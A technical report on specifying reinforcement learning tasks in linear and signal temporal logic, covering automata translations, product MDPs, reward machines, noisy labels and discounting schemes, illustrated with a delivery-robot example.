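# Temporal logic task specifications in reinforcement learning, and the conflicts between safety and performance inside them

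## What it means to give a learning agent its whole task as a formula

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a high score. The score normally comes from a reward function, code in which an engineer has assigned a number to each situation. An engineer can also set the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time, such as "the lift never moves while its door is open". Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to check that systems behave correctly. One formula can cover both what the agent must achieve and what it must never do, and software then turns that formula into a reward.

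### States, actions and discounted reward

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies use only the current state, while others also use a memory of what has happened. Following a policy in an MDP produces a run, which is an endless sequence of states. Because the transitions are random, the same policy can produce different runs.

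In the ordinary set-up each state s carries a reward R(s), and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.35. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, but it also favours quick returns, perhaps more than the engineer wanted. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that the obvious cure for tasks without an end, a discount factor very close to 1, makes learning slow and potentially unstable.

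### What goes wrong with hand-written rewards

Writing a good R is hard. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% of them had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers also gave 30 experts a toy problem on a small grid, in which the agent should spend as many steps as possible well fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose optimal policy did something other than the task. Some errors arose because experts scored each situation by how good it looked, whereas the learning algorithm adds up the scores over time. For example, if the agent gets the same reward whenever it is not thirsty, whether or not it is hungry, it is optimal to stand at the water and drink.

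The same thing happens outside toy problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare staying parked with driving halfway and crashing. Staying parked is obviously better, but seven of the nine functions for which they could calculate the totals gave the crash a higher reward.

Language models now write many reward functions, but the problem remains. *RDA* (2026), a paper on one such automated system, reports that a robot whose reward came from an earlier system, Eureka, delivered its package by throwing it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several of these systems and describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than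 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark rewards were also easy to game. On a "walk" task, a humanoid robot that the researchers had scripted to hop along facing backwards earned a high score.

For some tasks, no reward on the current state will work, however carefully someone chooses the numbers. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. An agent must reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. Action 1 always fails, because it passes through a bad state for one step before reaching the goal. Action 2 reaches the goal without touching a bad state, except that with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. Action 2 is the right choice for any p below 1.

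With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of r for every step in a bad state, the single bad step under action 1 subtracts 0.8r from the return. Staying in a bad state forever subtracts 0.8r + 0.64r + …, or 4r, so the expected penalty under action 2 is 4pr. If p is 0.1, that penalty is 0.4r, and any r above 0.16 makes action 2 the better choice. If p is 0.3, the penalty is 1.2r, which is more than 0.8r, so raising r only makes action 2 look worse. Only negative values of r could then make action 2 the better choice, and those would reward the agent for bumping into things. So the engineer would need to know the slip probability before writing the reward, and might then find that no sensible reward exists.

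*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives the general result that, for each of three ways of stating a task, there are environments and tasks that no history-blind reward can capture. A reward with a little memory can handle Littman's example by penalizing the first bad state and ignoring the rest. A temporal logic formula determines what the agent has to remember, and software turns the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that stores this information.

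An engineer can still leave a requirement out of a formula. "Eventually the package is at the door" is true whether the package was thrown or set down gently. If breakage matters, the engineer has to put it in the formula, and this is as easy to forget in logic as in code. A formula does have the advantage of a fixed meaning, so "never" means the same thing regardless of the slip probability or the discount factor.

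### The operators

The most common of these languages is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas start from atomic propositions, basic facts such as "crash" or "goal" that are either true or false in a state. A labelling function maps each state to the facts true in it, so a run of states becomes a sequence of labels, and the formula is true or false of that whole sequence. The ordinary connectives "not", "and" and "or" combine facts. Four operators add time, and Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, illustrate two of them with textbook control problems:

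- G, "always". In cart-pole, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. The task is "G up": the pole is up at every step.
- F, "eventually". In mountain-car, a car has to get up a hill. The task is "F goal": at some step the car is at the goal.
- U, "until". Littman's task above is "(not bad) U goal". No bad state may come before the goal, and the goal must come. After that, bad states no longer matter.
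- X, "next". The formula "a and X a" means that a is true now and at the following step.

Until (U) is the basic operator of the three that cover more than the next step. "φ U ψ" holds if ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every step before that one. "F ψ" is short for "true U ψ", and "G φ" is short for "not F not φ".

Operators can be nested, and their order matters. The third control problem, swinging a pendulum up and holding it there, is written "F G up", which means the pendulum may swing freely at first but must stay upright from some moment on. The reverse order, "G F up", requires only that the pendulum be upright infinitely often, so one that keeps spinning through the top would satisfy it. More nesting can express longer tasks. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses the formula "F(A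 and X F(B and X F C)) and G not D", which requires the agent to visit A, then B, then C, and to avoid D throughout.

LTL describes discrete steps and true-or-false facts, whereas a robot's sensors report quantities such as metres and seconds, for which signal temporal logic (STL) is the usual language. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines a basic STL fact as an inequality μ(s) ≥ c, where μ is a real-valued measurement of the state and c is a threshold. Each of the operators G, F and U carries a time interval from a to b. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, then "G[a,b] (d ≥ 0.5)", with a = 0 and b = 30 seconds, means "stay at least half a metre from every obstacle for the next 30 seconds". If F replaces G, the interval becomes a deadline. Because the basic facts compare quantities, a formula also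 has a robustness, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates it.

### Safety, liveness and what a finite run can settle

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows in a finite stretch of behaviour and cannot be undone later. For example, once a crash occurs, "G not crash" is permanently false. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and the standard example is "F goal". No finite stretch of behaviour can show a violation, because the good thing might still happen later. Every requirement on infinite runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

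"Safety" and "liveness" are technical terms here, and their meanings differ from everyday usage. "G up" is a safety property even though a toppled pole endangers nobody. "Reach the goal within 50 steps" is also a safety property, because a failure can be observed after step 50; adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. The definitions also apply to sequences of labels, regardless of what a particular environment makes possible. A robot stuck in a ditch has not violated "F goal" after any finite number of steps, although an observer may be quite sure that it will never arrive.

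The logicians Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted temporal properties into finer classes in 1987. Four of these classes matter most here, and they are easiest to tell apart by what someone watching a run could conclude before it ends.

| Class | Example | Can a finite run prove it true? | Can a finite run prove it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon | a and X a | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantee | F goal | Yes | No |
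| Safety | G not crash | No | Yes |
| Recurrence | G F office | No | No |

A finite-horizon formula is always settled as true or false within a fixed number of steps. The finite-horizon formulas are exactly those in both the guarantee and safety classes. Recurrence formulas require something to happen infinitely often, so no finite run settles them. Real specifications mix the classes. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must keep returning to two offices (recurrence), stay out of the conference room while it is busy (safety) and visit the break room at least once (guarantee). The distinctions matter in practice because a learning agent has only finite runs to learn from.

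### Satisfaction probability

In a random environment, there may be no policy that makes the formula true on every run. The usual objective is therefore the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run under a given policy makes the formula true. Yang and colleagues write it as an expected score, where a run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses the same primary objective for STL in environments where the time between observations is random.

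The score gives no partial credit. Under the A-B-C formula, a run that visits A and B but never reaches C scores 0, the same as a run that heads straight for D. The agent gets a single yes or no for a whole trajectory, and early in training the answer is nearly always no. Brozovich and colleagues name this as one of the two basic difficulties in learning from formulas. The other is that the agent needs memory. An agent in a corridor between A and B should turn one way if it has already been to A and the other way if it has not, but the corridor looks the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only the current state cannot get this right.

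### The whole task, or only its limits

Engineers use temporal logic in reinforcement learning in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the formula specifies the entire task. Reaching C and avoiding D are both clauses of the formula, the reward comes from it, and the agent maximises only the probability of satisfying it. In the second, the formula specifies only the safety constraints, and an ordinary reward function, with the usual problems of reward functions, defines the task.

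*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts safe-learning methods by how strongly they guarantee safety. With soft constraints, safety is part of what the agent optimises, but the agent may still act unsafely, especially early in training. Methods with probabilistic guarantees use a probabilistic model to restrict the agent's actions, but they don't block every unsafe one. Methods with hard guarantees allow only actions that a separate check has verified, which requires a trustworthy model of the environment's safety-relevant behaviour. The paper classes formulas that software has turned into rewards as soft constraints. Such a formula defines exactly what counts as a violation, but this does not by itself stop the agent from committing one.

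"Performance" is ambiguous too. It can mean finishing the task, which the formula already includes as a clause like "F goal". It can also mean doing the task well by some measure such as time or energy. Plain LTL does little to capture this, since "F goal" is equally true whether the agent arrives at step 10 or step 10,000. Adding a deadline to the formula helps somewhat, and another option is to add a second objective outside it. Kazemi and colleagues first maximise the satisfaction probability and then, among the policies that achieve the maximum, look for the one with the highest average reward per step.

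### A delivery robot

The rest of this report uses the example of a robot that has to deliver a package. Its formula is "F goal and G not crash", which means that it must eventually reach the goal and never crash. The first clause is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. (Manna and Pnueli call a logical combination of guarantee and safety formulas an obligation.) The formula is the robot's whole task, and there is no other reward.

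At the start, the robot can take a short route, take a long route or wait where it is. On the long route it sometimes gets stuck where it can neither reach the goal nor crash. Once it has delivered, crashed or got stuck, it stays that way for the rest of the run.

| Choice | Steps to deliver | Delivers | Crashes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Long route | 20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 (stuck safely) |
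| Wait forever | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |

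## Turning a linear temporal logic formula into an automaton

Some tasks cannot be specified by a reward that depends only on the current state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example called Coffee. An agent on a grid must visit a coffee machine and then an office, and entering the office should earn a reward of 1 only if the agent has already visited the machine.

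Tasks without an end have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can remain even if the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state. For some environments and objectives, every such reward has an optimal policy, judged by long-run average reward, that falls short of the best satisfaction probability. ("ω-regular" objectives are the properties of infinite sequences that the automata below can express. LTL covers a subset of them.)

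An engineer could fix Coffee by adding "has been to the machine" to the state. An automaton does this systematically for a whole formula. It has a finite set of states, and at each step it reads the current label and moves to its next state according to fixed rules.

### The robot's automaton

The delivery robot's formula, "F goal and G not crash", needs three automaton states. In "open", the robot has neither delivered nor crashed. In "done", it has reached the goal and been safe so far. The third is a trap state, from which the formula can no longer come true. The automaton starts in "open" and moves as follows:

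| Current state | Label has neither fact | Label has goal only | Label has crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | done | trap |
| done | done | done | trap |
| trap | trap | trap | trap |

It accepts a run if it is in "done" infinitely often.

On the label sequence "nothing, nothing, goal, goal, goal, …", the automaton stays in "open" for two steps, then moves to "done" and remains there, so it accepts. On "nothing, goal, nothing, crash, nothing, …", it moves to "done" at the goal and to the trap at the crash, so it rejects. The robot can't produce the second sequence, because it stays put after a delivery. But the translation uses only the formula, so the automaton has to cover sequences that this environment rules out.

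A robot that waits forever keeps the automaton in "open". The automaton never enters the trap, but it never reaches "done" either, so it rejects the run even though no single step went wrong.

### From finite traces to infinite runs

If every run ends, a simpler machine, the deterministic finite automaton, is enough. From each state, it has exactly one next state for each label, and it accepts a run that ends in an accepting state. It can represent any formula of LTL on finite traces, a variant of the logic for runs of any finite length.

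*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) outlines the translation in three steps. The first turns the formula into an alternating automaton, in which one move can require several branches to succeed together. This takes linear time. The second step uses a subset construction to produce a nondeterministic automaton, in which a label may allow several next states. The third uses another subset construction to make the automaton deterministic, by tracking the set of all states that the nondeterministic automaton could be in. An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ such sets. Both constructions can cause this exponential growth, so the final automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. According to *DeepDFA* (2026), it is often quite small in practice.

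Infinite runs have no last state, so they need a different acceptance rule. For a pure safety property, the automaton accepts every run that never enters the trap state. "G not crash" needs only a safe state and a trap state, so its automaton accepts every run that stays in the safe state.

A deterministic Büchi automaton can also handle recurrence. It accepts a run that visits accepting states infinitely often, as the robot's automaton does with "done". For an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, Manganaris and colleagues draw a three-state automaton. As the robot visits the offices, the automaton moves in a cycle, passing through its accepting state once per round.

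Such a cycle fixes the order in which visits count. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid this by using a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets and requires a run to visit each infinitely often. They add one bit of memory per set, switch it on when the run visits that set, and clear all the bits once the run has visited every set.

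Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express "eventually always". Suppose one accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy "F G up", the formula from the previous section which says that the pendulum eventually stays up. On the sequence "up, up, up, …", it must reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. If we then insert one "down" and continue with "up", the formula is still true, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. Inserting another "down" after every such visit produces a sequence in which the pendulum falls infinitely often, which the automaton accepts even though the formula is false. The argument depends on determinism, since later labels cannot change the states that a deterministic automaton has already passed through.

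A Rabin automaton solves this with a richer acceptance rule, which uses one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. A run is accepted if, for at least one pair, the transitions in B occur only finitely often and some transition in G occurs infinitely often. "F G up" then needs only one state with two loops, one for "down" in B and one for "up" in G. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula, but Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that existing ways of deriving rewards from them could lead to the wrong policy, and used limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs) instead.

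### Automata that guess

An LDBA keeps the simple Büchi rule and adds a limited form of guessing. For "F G up", it can have a waiting state, an accepting committed state and a trap. In the waiting state, the automaton ignores the labels and may jump to the committed state at any time without reading one. The jump is a guess that the pendulum will stay up from then on, and a single "down" afterwards leads to the trap. The automaton accepts a sequence if at least one way of guessing succeeds. If the last "down" occurs at step 40, any jump after step 40 succeeds.

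In general, an LDBA has an initial part without accepting transitions and an accepting part that it never leaves. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses a common form in which the only nondeterministic transitions are the jumps from the initial part to the accepting part.

Hahn and colleagues build their limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) from an ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automaton. The initial part of the LDBA tracks the set of states that the original automaton could be in. At the jump out of this part, the LDBA nondeterministically selects a subset of those states. It then tracks the set S of states reachable from that subset, and the set S′ of states in S reachable by a path with an accepting transition since the last reset. When S′ equals S, the LDBA makes an accepting transition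 and resets S′ to empty. If this happens infinitely often, some path through the original automaton has infinitely many accepting transitions. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives a more direct translation from LTL to LDBAs, and also covers translations to Rabin and nondeterministic Büchi automata.

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express every LTL formula, but using it directly can fail because its guesses may depend on the future. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an automaton that accepts every infinite sequence of a's and b's, but must guess each letter before reading it. A wrong guess leaves it with no valid move. If a fair coin determines the letters, the chance that the first n guesses are all correct is 1/2ⁿ, so the probability of an accepted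 run is 0, even though the property holds with probability 1.

Suppose the agent picks both its actions and the automaton's guesses, knowing only the past. Its highest probability of producing an accepted run cannot exceed the highest probability of satisfying the formula, but it may be lower. An automaton is "good for MDPs" if these two probabilities are equal in every MDP.

Deterministic automata always pass this test because they make no guesses. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) warn in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* that not every LDBA construction is suitable. For example, an automaton that guesses only the next letter and accepts everything after a correct guess is limit-deterministic. But when the coin picks the letters, it accepts only half the time, even though the property it represents is always true. The guess in "F G up" is harmless because the agent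 can postpone it until the pendulum is in a state from which it can be kept upright forever.

### The product MDP

To plan or learn with an automaton, software runs it alongside the environment. In this product MDP, a state is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. If T(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, L(s′) is the label of s′, and δ gives the automaton's next state, the transition rule is

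T×((s, q), a)((s′, q′)) = T(s, a)(s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment supplies all the randomness, and the automaton updates according to the environment's transitions. Some papers use L(s), the label of the state the agent is leaving, which makes the automaton lag by one step. With an LDBA, each possible jump becomes an extra action that changes q and leaves s unchanged.

If each of the delivery robot's routes counts as a single move, the environment has four states: start, delivered, crashed and stuck. Pairing these with the three automaton states gives twelve combinations, but the robot can reach only four of them.

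| Product state | Action | Next product state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start, open) | short route | (delivered, done) | 0.95 |
| (start, open) | short route | (crashed, trap) | 0.05 |
| (start, open) | long route | (delivered, done) | 0.90 |
| (start, open) | long route | (stuck, open) | 0.10 |
| (start, open) | wait | (start, open) | 1 |

The other three reachable states lead only to themselves.

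An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can remain forever and get from any state to any other. Under every policy, an infinite run eventually settles in some end component with probability 1. Once inside, the agent can take every action in the component infinitely often. If the component contains an accepting transition, the agent can therefore satisfy a Büchi condition with probability 1, and the component is called an accepting end component. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the condition equals the highest achievable probability of ending in an accepting end component.

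The robot's product has four end components, one for each reachable state, and only (delivered, done) is accepting. The robot reaches it with probability 0 by waiting forever, 0.90 by taking the long route and 0.95 by taking the short route. The best satisfaction probability is therefore 0.95, achieved by the short route, on which the robot crashes with probability 0.05.

If the transition probabilities are known, standard graph algorithms can find the accepting end components and compute the best way to reach them. A learning agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it needs a reward that leads it there.

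### Reward machines

A reward machine is also a finite-state machine that reads labels, but its transitions output numerical rewards. For Coffee, it starts in one state, moves to another when the agent reaches the coffee machine, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that an ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one state. More states let the reward depend on any feature of the history that a finite set of regular expressions can describe.

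That makes reward machines weaker than LTL in one respect. They can react to any finite history of this kind but have no acceptance rule for infinite runs, so *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) classes them with regular expressions. How much this matters depends on how the rewards are combined over time. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives a general translation from ω-regular objectives to reward machines that preserves optimal policies when the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Difficulties arise when the agent instead maximises the usual discounted sum.

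*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols four rooms and earns a reward for each complete round. An electrical wire hangs across the shortest path. The robot can take a longer route or try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. A discounted reward per round can favour the repair, because shorter rounds make up for the risk. If the task is to keep patrolling forever, avoiding the wire is better.

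Reward machines can express preferences that a yes-or-no automaton cannot. In another of the paper's examples, a robot may collect mail and coffee in either order, but collecting the mail first is better because the coffee stays hot. The paper combines the two formalisms by marking some transitions of a reward machine as accepting. The agent first maximises the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, and then the discounted reward. In the patrol example, it learned to avoid the wire.

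### Size and memory

In the worst case, translating a formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton produces an automaton doubly exponential in the formula's length. A bound of 2^(2ⁿ), for example, is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that LDBAs are only singly exponential in size if no "until" occurs inside an "always", but are otherwise close in size to a Rabin automaton. No better translation can remove the worst case altogether, because finding the best satisfaction probability of an LTL formula in a known MDP is complete for doubly exponential time, as *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) notes.

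Practical formulas usually produce automata far below this limit, but size still matters because the product can have as many states as the number of environment states times the number of automaton states. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) describes automaton size as a major factor in how well the approach scales, and presents a method that significantly reduces the number of states.

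Guesses also make learning harder. The subset construction can create an exponential number of possible jumps, and the agent has to find a good one by trial and error and cannot undo a bad one. *Good-for-MDPs Automata* therefore proposes "slim" automata, in which each state has at most two next states for a given label. They are not usually limit-deterministic, but they are good for MDPs.

The agent still needs the automaton after training. A policy on the product depends only on the current pair (s, q), but it needs memory when run in the environment, because q depends on the past. The agent must keep reading labels to track q.

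### Wrong labels

Everything so far assumes correct labels, but in practice labels come from sensors or image classifiers, and one mistake can have permanent effects. Suppose the delivery robot's crash sensor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step while the robot is moving. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 5% over the 5 steps of the short route and 18% over the 20 steps of the long one. Any false alarm sends the automaton to the trap, so the apparent satisfaction probability drops from 0.95 to 0.90 for the short route and from 0.90 to 0.74 for the long one, even though the long route never crashes.

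An obvious response is to keep a probability for each automaton state, but the sensor's accuracy rating alone is not enough to calculate these probabilities. Parac and colleagues consider a grid of 108 squares with two coffee machines and a sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent is at a machine is only about 65%, because false alarms from the other 106 squares are a little more than half as common as correct detections.

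*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) shows that updating these probabilities step by step can also go wrong. Its mining robot cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. If the robot digs at a square that it thinks has a 0.3 chance of containing gold, its belief that it has gold should be 0.3 however often it digs there. An update that treats each dig as independent evidence gives 0.51 after two digs and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k. The agent trained with this update repeatedly dug at the same square. In a simulated kitchen, an agent with the same kind of update often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the chores were done went up. Another agent, which used yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, often reversed through red lights, when its forward-facing camera could not see the signal.

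The successful method trained a neural network to predict the machine's state from the whole history. Agents with this network did about as well as agents with the true labels. But outside the toy mining problem, the network needed 2,000 training episodes labeled with the correct machine states for each task, which may be hard to get on a real robot.

Parac and colleagues have since gone further by learning the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their agents solved three office tasks with a 90% accurate sensor and performed about as well as agents with a correct, handwritten machine. The conditions were favourable, though, because in the main experiments only the sensors for the first step of a task were noisy, and the agent always received correct information about whether it had completed the task. The method also treats successive readings as independent when it updates its beliefs,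 the assumption that failed in the gold mine. At 80% accuracy, agents could still learn to visit three locations in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five, because traces without label errors become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

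## Turning automaton acceptance into a numerical reward

A run of the product MDP succeeds if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often, no matter when the first one comes or how long the agent goes between them. But standard learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, which depends on both. So the obvious reward, 1 for every accepting transition, can lead the agent to learn the wrong policy.

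Delay is one source of error. Suppose the delivery robot's short route becomes more dangerous, so that it delivers with probability 0.85 and crashes otherwise. The long route still delivers with probability 0.90 and is now the better choice. If the robot gets a reward of 1 on delivery and γ is 0.99, the 5-step short route is worth 0.85 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.808 and the 20-step long route is worth 0.90 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.736, so the robot learns to take the short route. The long route has the higher value only if γ¹⁵ is greater than 0.85/0.90, so γ must exceed about 0.9962. If the long route took 200 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.9997. A suitable γ depends on travel times and probabilities that nobody knows before training.

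Differences in how often the agent visits accepting states can also make it prefer a policy that is less likely to satisfy the specification. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example with two actions. Action A always leads to an accepting state, which the agent then revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per visit, the expected discounted return is 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B, so the agent prefers B whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the agent prefers B even if B succeeds with probability only 0.51. Raising γ makes this worse, because the threshold falls towards 1/2.

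### Rewards from the Rabin condition

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt at a reward for this kind of learning, using a deterministic Rabin automaton. For one chosen pair (B, G), the agent gets a reward R₊ for each transition in G, a penalty R₋ for each one in B, and 0 otherwise. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, this method works for at least one pair, provided the penalty is large enough relative to R₊ and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

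In their 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues refuted the claim with a grid of four cells. In each cell the agent can rest or "go". Going takes it to the other cell in the same row with probability p, and to the other cell in the same column with probability 1 − p. The starting cell's row neighbour is labelled g₀, its column neighbour g₁, and the diagonal cell b. The formula is "(F G g₀ or F G g₁) and G not b", so the agent must settle in one of the two good cells without ever entering the bad one. It can do this with probability 1 by going once and then resting forever.

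The Rabin automaton has one pair for each good cell, and the reward uses only one of them. If it uses the pair for g₀, an agent that lands on g₁ has already succeeded but moves again, because its reward depends on reaching g₀. That move takes it to the bad cell with probability p and back to the start with probability 1 − p. Its chance x of settling on g₀ satisfies x = p + (1 − p)²x, so x = 1/(2 − p). For p = 1/2 this is 2/3, and the agent ends up in the bad cell a third of the time. With the pair for g₁, the chance of settling on g₁ is 1/(1 + p), which is also 2/3 for p = 1/2.

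The reward can fail even with a single pair that has nothing to penalise. In another of their examples, one action satisfies the formula with certainty, but an agent that maximises average reward chooses a risky action instead when a probability in the environment exceeds 1/2. This is another case of the frequency problem. Switching to a Büchi automaton removes the choice between pairs, but the reward still must not depend on frequency.

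### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues solved this by adding a target state t to the product. Every accepting transition sends the agent to t with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number slightly below 1. The agent maximises its probability of reaching t. A run with k accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, however long the delays between them, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1.

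The agent gets some credit for failing runs, because a run may take some number k of accepting transitions before it fails. Since 1 − ζᵏ is at most k(1 − ζ), the expected credit is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles in its final end component. Let δ be the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. If (1 − ζ)f is less than δ, a policy that maximizes expected reward also maximizes the satisfaction probability. The product has finitely many deterministic policies, so f is finite, δ is positive and a suitable ζ always exists. But f and δ depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

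If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ works in theory, because only such policies reach t with probability 1. In practice, numerical learning can fail when ζ is too low. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with two chains of states. One had accepting transitions throughout but ended in failure, while the other led to success. With ζ close to 0, the learner estimated the same value for both chains and picked between them at random, so it satisfied the formula half the time. At higher ζ it chose correctly, but its estimate for the failing chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

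Safety formulas are especially vulnerable, because a run can collect an accepting transition at every step until it crashes. For the formula "G not crash" with ζ = 0.99, a policy that stays safe for 300 steps and then always crashes scores 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, even though its satisfaction probability is 0. A policy that crashes immediately with probability 0.06, and otherwise stays safe forever, scores only 0.94, so the agent would choose the policy that always crashes. Raising ζ to 0.9999 cuts that policy's score to about 0.03.

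The delivery robot doesn't have this problem because its only accepting state is "done", which it never leaves after delivering. Its score therefore equals its satisfaction probability for every ζ.

### Two discount factors, or one that pauses

A high ζ makes rewards rare. At ζ = 0.9999, the agent takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches t and receives a reward. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead rewards the agent along the way and uses two discount factors. As *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) summarises the scheme, the agent gets a reward of 1 − γ_B in an accepting state and discounts the future by γ_B. In all other states it gets no reward and discounts by γ, which is closer to 1.

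In the example with actions A and B, A is now worth (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_Bγ). If both factors are 0.99, this is about 0.50, as before. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, it is about 0.99, close to the true probability of 1. Non-accepting steps barely reduce the value as long as 1 − γ is much smaller than 1 − γ_B. Alur and colleagues restate the guarantee that, above some threshold for the discount factors, every policy that is optimal for the reward is optimal for the formula. The threshold again depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Travel time still reduces the value slightly, so the robot with the dangerous short route needs a γ above 0.9962 here too.

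Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, reduce this to one factor, which applies only when the agent takes an accepting transition. The accepting transition that follows i earlier ones pays ζⁱ, because ζⁱ is the probability that the run would still be going under the random-ending scheme. Multiplied by 1 − ζ, the rewards for k accepting transitions sum to

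(1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − ζᵏ,

which is exactly the probability of reaching t. The agent therefore has the same optimal policies as before, but gets its first reward at the first accepting transition. Voloshin and colleagues use the same kind of discount under the name "eventual discounting".

The table compares the schemes on three choices between two policies, with the better policy listed first. Values are scaled so that a policy certain to make an accepting visit at every step is worth 1.

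| Choice | Satisfaction probability | Ordinary discounting (0.99) | Two factors (0.99 and 0.9999) | Eventual discounting (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route / dangerous short route | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.736 / 0.808 | 0.898 / 0.850 | 0.900 / 0.850 |
| Certain success, visits every second step / 60% chance of success, visits every step | 1 / 0.60 | 0.503 / 0.600 | 0.990 / 0.600 | 1 / 0.600 |
| 6% risk of an immediate crash / certain crash after 300 steps | 0.94 / 0 | 0.940 / 0.951 | 0.940 / 0.951 | 0.940 / 0.951 |

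All three schemes get the last choice wrong at these settings. Voloshin and colleagues show that the best policy under eventual discounting falls short of the highest satisfaction probability by at most 2 ln(1/γ) × O, where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits on failing runs under any policy the agent may use. If O is 300, the bound is about 0.06 at γ = 0.9999, but about 6 at γ = 0.99, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. O is infinite for some sets of policies. For example, an agent that can crash at will and randomise freely can make the expected time before its crash arbitrarily long.

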